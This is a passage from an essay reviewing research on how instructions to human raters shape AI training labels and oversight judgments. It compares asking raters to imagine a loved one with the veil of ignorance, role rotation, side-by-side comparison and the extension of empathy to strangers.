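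Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that insiders did not, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. The two kinds of disagreement were more even for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

Some of the 27.5% is probably due to chance, because three people are a small sample of any group. If 30% of a group would call a post toxic, and a majority of three people decides its label, two sets of three from that group would disagree about a third of the time. But chance alone would produce missed and exaggerated harm equally often, so the imbalance between them is better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5% total.

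Suvarna and colleagues added context to posts by placing them inside invented online conversations. Disagreement between outsiders and insiders then fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm.

The source of the labels also affected the models trained on them. The researchers trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 other posts, using insiders' ratings as the correct answers. Accuracy was 64.3% before training, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels, 75.2% after training on insiders' labels and 74.9% after training on both. Training on any of these sets raised accuracy by at least 8 percentage points, while the gap between the insider-trained and outsider-trained models was about 19 posts. The insider-trained model also had an advantage because the test used insiders' ratings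 as the correct answers.

An instruction that makes every rater more severe would help outsiders catch harm to Asian people that they now miss, but it would also make them exaggerate harm to women and LGBTQ people even more often. Someone who tested it only on posts about Asian people would see only the improvement.

### Asking whether someone broke a rule

A guideline can change how severe ratings are without mentioning anyone's perspective. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in the dress code.

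One group of participants saw 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule and said whether each of three features was present, without knowing about the rule. The researchers counted an item as breaking the rule if a participant reported any of the features. Another group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. Twenty people judged each item in each condition. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

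People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 individual features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report that the feature was present.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Telling the first group what the judgments were for, such as whether clothes suited an office, did not remove it. The order of the questions about features and the verdict made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could hurt someone. Wrongly describing a skirt as short is only a factual mistake, but wrongly finding that its wearer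 broke the dress code may harm her.

Models trained on the factual labels learned the harsher standard and wrongly reported more violations. On average across the settings, using these labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. The comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct, so someone who thinks people are too forgiving of forum abuse might prefer the models trained on factual labels.

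The effect was weakest for the forum comments, which most resemble the text that chatbot raters judge. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels under the two methods, compared with 37.8% of meals. Telling participants that the comments should be respectful raised the figure for comments to about 10%, so even a short explanation of a task's purpose can affect how people label text.

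### What to expect from a loved-one prompt

None of these studies asked raters to imagine a loved one, so what follows is inference.

As in reviews of individual decisions, the effect would probably depend on the loved one's role. A moderator has a reason to rate a comment more harshly if she imagines her brother as its target, and to read it more charitably if she imagines him as its author.

Asking raters factual questions might limit the effect but wouldn't necessarily remove it. A rater who imagines her father reading a chatbot's answer is unlikely to misread a dose of 400 milligrams. She could more easily change her mind about whether the answer contains "a clear warning", because clarity is a matter of judgment. Participants in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues reported fewer features when they were enforcing a rule, so separating facts from verdicts doesn't guarantee that raters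 will report the same facts.

Much of the data used to train chatbots comes from comparisons between answers, which are less vulnerable than individual ratings to a shift that affects every answer equally. Suppose a rater would score two answers 2 and 3 for harm. If imagining her father adds 0.5 to both scores, she still prefers the first answer. But if the first gives an exact dose and the second only advises seeing a doctor, imagining him might add 1.5 to the first score and nothing to the second. The scores would then be 3.5 and 3, and her preference would reverse. A model trained on such preferences would learn to be more cautious about doses with every user. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* supports using comparisons instead of majority votes, but comparisons can't remove a shift that applies to only one kind of answer.

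Asking raters to imagine a loved one has one advantage over asking them to imagine a stranger: they know their own relatives much better. For *EMPA* (2026), a project on evaluating empathy, annotators tried to judge replies as people unlike themselves would, including elite climbers and people with rare diseases. They disagreed substantially, and their ratings often relied on stereotypes. However, different raters' relatives have different needs, so with the two or three raters that some projects use, the label could depend heavily on which relatives they happened to imagine.

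If most raters imagine someone from the majority group, averaging their ratings will preserve any bias towards that group. Quality checks could make the bias worse. Pandita and colleagues removed the raters who agreed least with the rest, a common way to clean data, and most measures of agreement rose, as expected. Under a loved-one prompt, the same check could remove a rater because she was the only one picturing a relative who uses a wheelchair.

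Before changing a guideline, a developer could test the effect of asking raters to imagine a loved one. It could randomly assign raters to label the same items with or without this instruction, train one model on each set of labels, and compare both models' answers with ratings from the people affected. The comparison should report missed and exaggerated harm separately for each group.

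## Instructions that ask for impartial imagination instead

Evaluators can imagine the people a decision affects without pretending that one of them is family. The best-tested method is the *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose a rule without knowing which of the affected people they will be. In experiments, the veil made people more willing to help the worst-off and removed a difference between older and younger people's judgments. These experiments measured which rules people preferred, so they don't show whether the veil helps anyone find an AI system's mistakes.

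### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance in 1971 as a way to find fair principles for a society. He imagined people agreeing on principles without knowing their own wealth, race, sex, talents or social position. Nobody can hold out for a principle that favours them, because nobody knows which one would. Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but expected people to choose whatever produced the highest average welfare, since that gives the best expected outcome to someone with an equal chance of being anyone.

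Researchers can't make participants forget who they are, but they can hide from them a position that matters within the experiment. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes how Frohlich and Oppenheimer did this with 34 groups of five students. The students compared four rules for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting inequality. After they chose a rule, a random draw put each student in one of five income classes, and each received a dollar for every $10,000 of that income.

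A reviewer will never be the applicant, so she can only imagine taking part in a draw, for example by supposing that she has an equal chance of being either of two patients who need the same hospital bed.

### A rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the veil of ignorance to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a bonus, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would add to the group's harvest. The assistant could either help the players who started with the greatest disadvantage or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others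 found out afterwards.

Gabriel and McKee (2023) report in *How can we build human values into AI?* that almost 75% of people behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the worst-off. They give two inconsistent figures for people who knew which field was theirs. One is almost 25%, and the other is about half the share behind the veil, which would be around 37%.

The table shows each study's effect as an odds ratio. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did so.

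| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No reliable difference |

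The two large studies give the most precise estimates, and their effects are much smaller than the first study's. Participants in the fifth study saw bar charts of what each rule would do but no description in words. An auditor who sees only a chart of error rates is in a similar position, so a veil prompt for auditors should probably also explain in words what each policy does.

The researchers also tested whether people kept to their choices. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule the participant would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who had gained from their rule but would now lose from it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest,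 the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%. The fourth and fifth studies found no reliable difference in how often people repeated their choices.

The gap between 66% and 30% doesn't necessarily mean that the veil strengthened anyone's commitment. Some people who knew they had a sparse field must have chosen to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so they had good reason to switch once they had a dense field. The second round was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping to a principle.

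Weidinger and colleagues attribute the veil's effect mainly to thoughts about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some who helped the worst-off for another reason may have called their choice fair afterward.

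The choice between two rules also left out the compromise that did well in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's research, which combined a guaranteed minimum with a high average. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call their work a proof of concept and say experiments like theirs can't replace democratic ways of choosing principles for AI.

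### Who should get the last ventilator

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, tested the veil of ignorance on a problem hospitals feared facing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and staff are already preparing to use it on that patient. A 25-year-old arrived moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80.

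Half the participants judged whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. The others first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient and said what they would want the doctor to do, purely out of self-interest. They then answered the same moral question as the first group.

| Found it acceptable to save the younger patient | No veil exercise | After the veil exercise |
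|---|---|---|
| First experiment (414 people) | 53% | 66% |
| Second experiment (1,256 people) | 53% | 61% |
| Second experiment, aged 60 or over (110 people) | 33% | 62% |

These figures leave out people who failed a comprehension check, which happened more often in the veil group. Including them hardly changes the second experiment's result (61% against 53%).

Huang and colleagues used participants' ages to check for self-interest. Without the exercise, older people were much less willing than younger people to save the 25-year-old, but after it, age made no reliable difference. They conclude that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias. That is plausible, but older people may also have had principled reasons to respect the order of arrival, and the group aged 60 or over was small.

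The bias in this experiment favoured people of one's own age. A reviewer who imagines her 65-year-old father as the patient might react like the older participants who did not do the veil exercise, but nobody has tested whether the exercise would cancel a bias towards a relative.

### Whether the veil builds in the answer

Asking participants to decide who gets the ventilator from behind a veil of ignorance nearly gives them the answer. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect 27.5 more years of life if the doctor saves the younger one, and 7.5 if the doctor saves the older one. A person who believes that arriving first gives a patient a claim to the ventilator, however many years are at stake, can't easily express that belief when choosing out of self-interest. The exercise may therefore have persuaded people to count years of life instead of making them fairer.

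What people are told behind a veil of ignorance can also change what they choose. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked 239 Italians to choose between three manoeuvres for a self-driving car about to hit three pedestrians. The first mainly protected the passenger, the second saved the most people, and the third spread the risk so that nobody's chance of survival fell below 38%. Participants knew they could be anyone involved. When they saw only four unlabelled survival chances, 64% chose to save the most people and 33% chose to spread the risk. When labels showed which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, the figures were 52% and 42%. Everyone saw the unlabelled version first, so the order may explain part of the change.

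Philosophers don't agree on what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance either. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* discusses Lara Buchak's argument, which starts from a choice like Rawls's but leads to a form of utilitarianism that weights people's interests by how well off they are relative to others. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) surveyed experiments in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and found that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences as a social planner. An official who decides other people's benefit claims is more like the planner, so asking her to imagine being a claimant could change her answer without making it more impartial.

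Defenders of the veil of ignorance can reply that every instruction contains some moral assumption. A loved-one prompt encourages people to give one person extra weight, while the veil assumes only that the choice shouldn't depend on who one is. The veil also doesn't always favour the same moral theory. People in the harvesting game gave priority to the worst-off, but people in the ventilator experiment moved towards saving the most years of life.

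An earlier experiment by Huang's group, with 735 people, suggests that impartiality matters as well as arithmetic. Some participants imagined a one-in-ten chance of being a self-driving car's passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. Others imagined the reverse odds. The first group, who had an equal chance of being each person, were later more willing to approve of sacrificing the passenger. Critics objected that for someone with a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, saving the pedestrians is also the selfish choice. They preferred to give participants an equal chance of being in each role. The reply therefore answers the charge that the veil always imposes one theory, but whoever writes the prompt still has to decide whether to give equal chances to people or to roles.

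The veil also doesn't help a reviewer notice that the system counted the same wage twice. Its defenders can accept this and use the veil only to decide how much evidence should justify an objection. In the earlier hospital-bed example, a reviewer who favoured her father objected once the chance of error reached 25% or 75%, depending on which patient he was. If she imagined being equally likely to be either patient, and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, she would object at 50%. A hospital could set that threshold when it writes its policy, and reviewers could then concentrate on the facts.

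Institutions can also keep reviewers from seeing details about an applicant, rather than asking them to imagine not knowing. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's veil of ignorance to explore deliberately withholding information that could bias a decision. For example, a bank could hide an applicant's name and photograph from the reviewer who checks the payslips. This approach doesn't depend on how hard the reviewer tries to be impartial.

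### A loved one in every role

A loved-one prompt could have a reviewer imagine the same relative in each affected role before deciding whether the system was right. She would imagine her father first as the patient who was denied the bed, then as the patient who received it. As in the earlier hospital-bed calculation, giving him the same extra weight in both roles would return her threshold to its original value.

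Asking people to imagine impartially is still a proposal. The closest evidence comes from crash dilemmas that allow for more than one role. *Moral Decision Making*, a review of this research, reports that people who considered the positions of both passenger and pedestrian favoured saving the most lives across several kinds of judgment. In an experiment by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, involving a relative changed the average judgment only when the relative was definitely in the car. This supports making the relative's role uncertain, but participants didn't have to imagine the relative in each role separately.

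Imagining each role in turn may not be enough to make people consistent. The Danish participants who judged crashes from every position still tended to protect whoever they were imagining at the time. Bruno and colleagues found something similar when participants made two choices without knowing their role and then learned what it was. Of those who learned they were a pedestrian, 72% then chose to save the most people, compared with only 28% of those who learned they were the passenger. Reviewers should therefore consider every role before giving a single verdict, and a test should vary the order of the roles in case the last one has the most influence.

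Rotation also gives small groups as much attention as large ones. Suppose a new system pays 90 claimants a week sooner and wrongly refuses 10. A reviewer who spends a minute imagining her sister in each group gives the 10 as much thought as the 90. This may be right if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a week's delay, but somebody should justify that weighting rather than accept it as a side effect of the exercise. The prompt also has to list every role, or reviewers will overlook people outside the file, such as a bank's other borrowers.

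### Two cases on the same screen

Another option is to show evaluators several cases together. Psychologists have tested this extensively with purchases and donations. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes a classic example with two dictionaries. One had 5,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Without a comparison, people have trouble judging whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

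The number of people a decision affects can be just as hard to judge without a comparison. In another experiment that Erlandsson describes, people who saw only one appeal offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. When they saw both appeals, they offered almost twice as much for the 200. A reviewer comparing two policies might notice that one wrongly refuses twice as many claimants, a difference she could miss if she were vividly picturing her sister.

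Erlandsson's ten studies, with 9,187 participants, compared judgments of single projects, side-by-side judgments and forced choices. Participants didn't prefer saving a smaller number of identified patients over a larger number of unidentified ones. But they favoured women over men only when they had to choose, so comparison can bring out a preference that separate ratings don't show. In *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019) found that showing two donation appeals together increased the perceived benefit of the cause people considered more important. If a reviewer already thinks that people like her family matter more, seeing two applicants together could strengthen that view.

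None of these experiments involved reviewing AI decisions. Comparing files side by side would probably be most useful for checking consistency. If two applicants have the same income and are missing the same form, a reviewer who excuses only one of them has to find a reason for the difference. She could still miss an error that affects both, because two wrong refusals look consistent. To catch it, she would have to check each file against the rules or ask the applicants what happened.

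### From one person to everyone affected

Rotation and the veil are meant to keep a relative, or oneself, from getting special treatment. A prompt could instead ask the evaluator to start with concern for a loved one and extend it to strangers, as Mengzi recommended to King Xuan. This approach depends on empathy and reasoning working together.

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, offers some evidence that they can. The study, mentioned earlier, compared 119 effective altruists and 65 organ donors with 176 people from the general population. Participants completed questionnaires on empathic concern, related traits and reasoning, and solved word problems that also measured reasoning. They then chose between more and less effective charities, divided money between themselves and people at different social distances,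 and judged people who helped distant strangers instead of giving less help to someone closer.

The organ donors scored higher than the general population on most of the empathy measures, and the effective altruists scored higher on several reasoning measures. When the researchers considered empathy and reasoning together, people with more empathy had more impartial attitudes to helping in all three groups. In the general population, people who reasoned well put more emphasis on effective help only if they were also high in empathy. These results count against the view that stronger empathy necessarily makes people more parochial.

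The study by Law and colleagues is much weaker evidence for a prompt. It measured lasting traits and didn't ask anyone to imagine a loved one, so it can't show what a minute of imagining would do to an ordinary reviewer. The result for the general population also came from an exploratory analysis. In the task closest to a reviewer's conflict, people judged someone who helps a stranger instead of a person close to them. Reasoning predicted more approval in the general population, but empathy had no reliable effect. Law and colleagues call for experiments that change people's empathy and reasoning, then have them choose between someone close and a stranger in greater need.

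Extending concern from a loved one to a stranger is also still a proposal. Schwitzgebel notes that it requires judging whether the stranger is similar in the ways that matter. A reviewer may know that her sister would want a phone call before a refusal, but a deaf applicant might need a letter. Imagining her sister can help the reviewer see what careful treatment looks like, but she still has to adapt it to each applicant.

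The prompt would also have to get a reviewer who imagines her sister to consider other people. It could ask, "What would you want someone to check before a system refused a person you love?" and then tell her to make the same checks for everyone the decision affects, adapting them to each person. A trial could compare this with the ordinary loved-one prompt, an instruction to stay objective, and a plain checklist. Reviewers would write their list of checks before opening any files, so they couldn't change it for an applicant who reminded them of their family.
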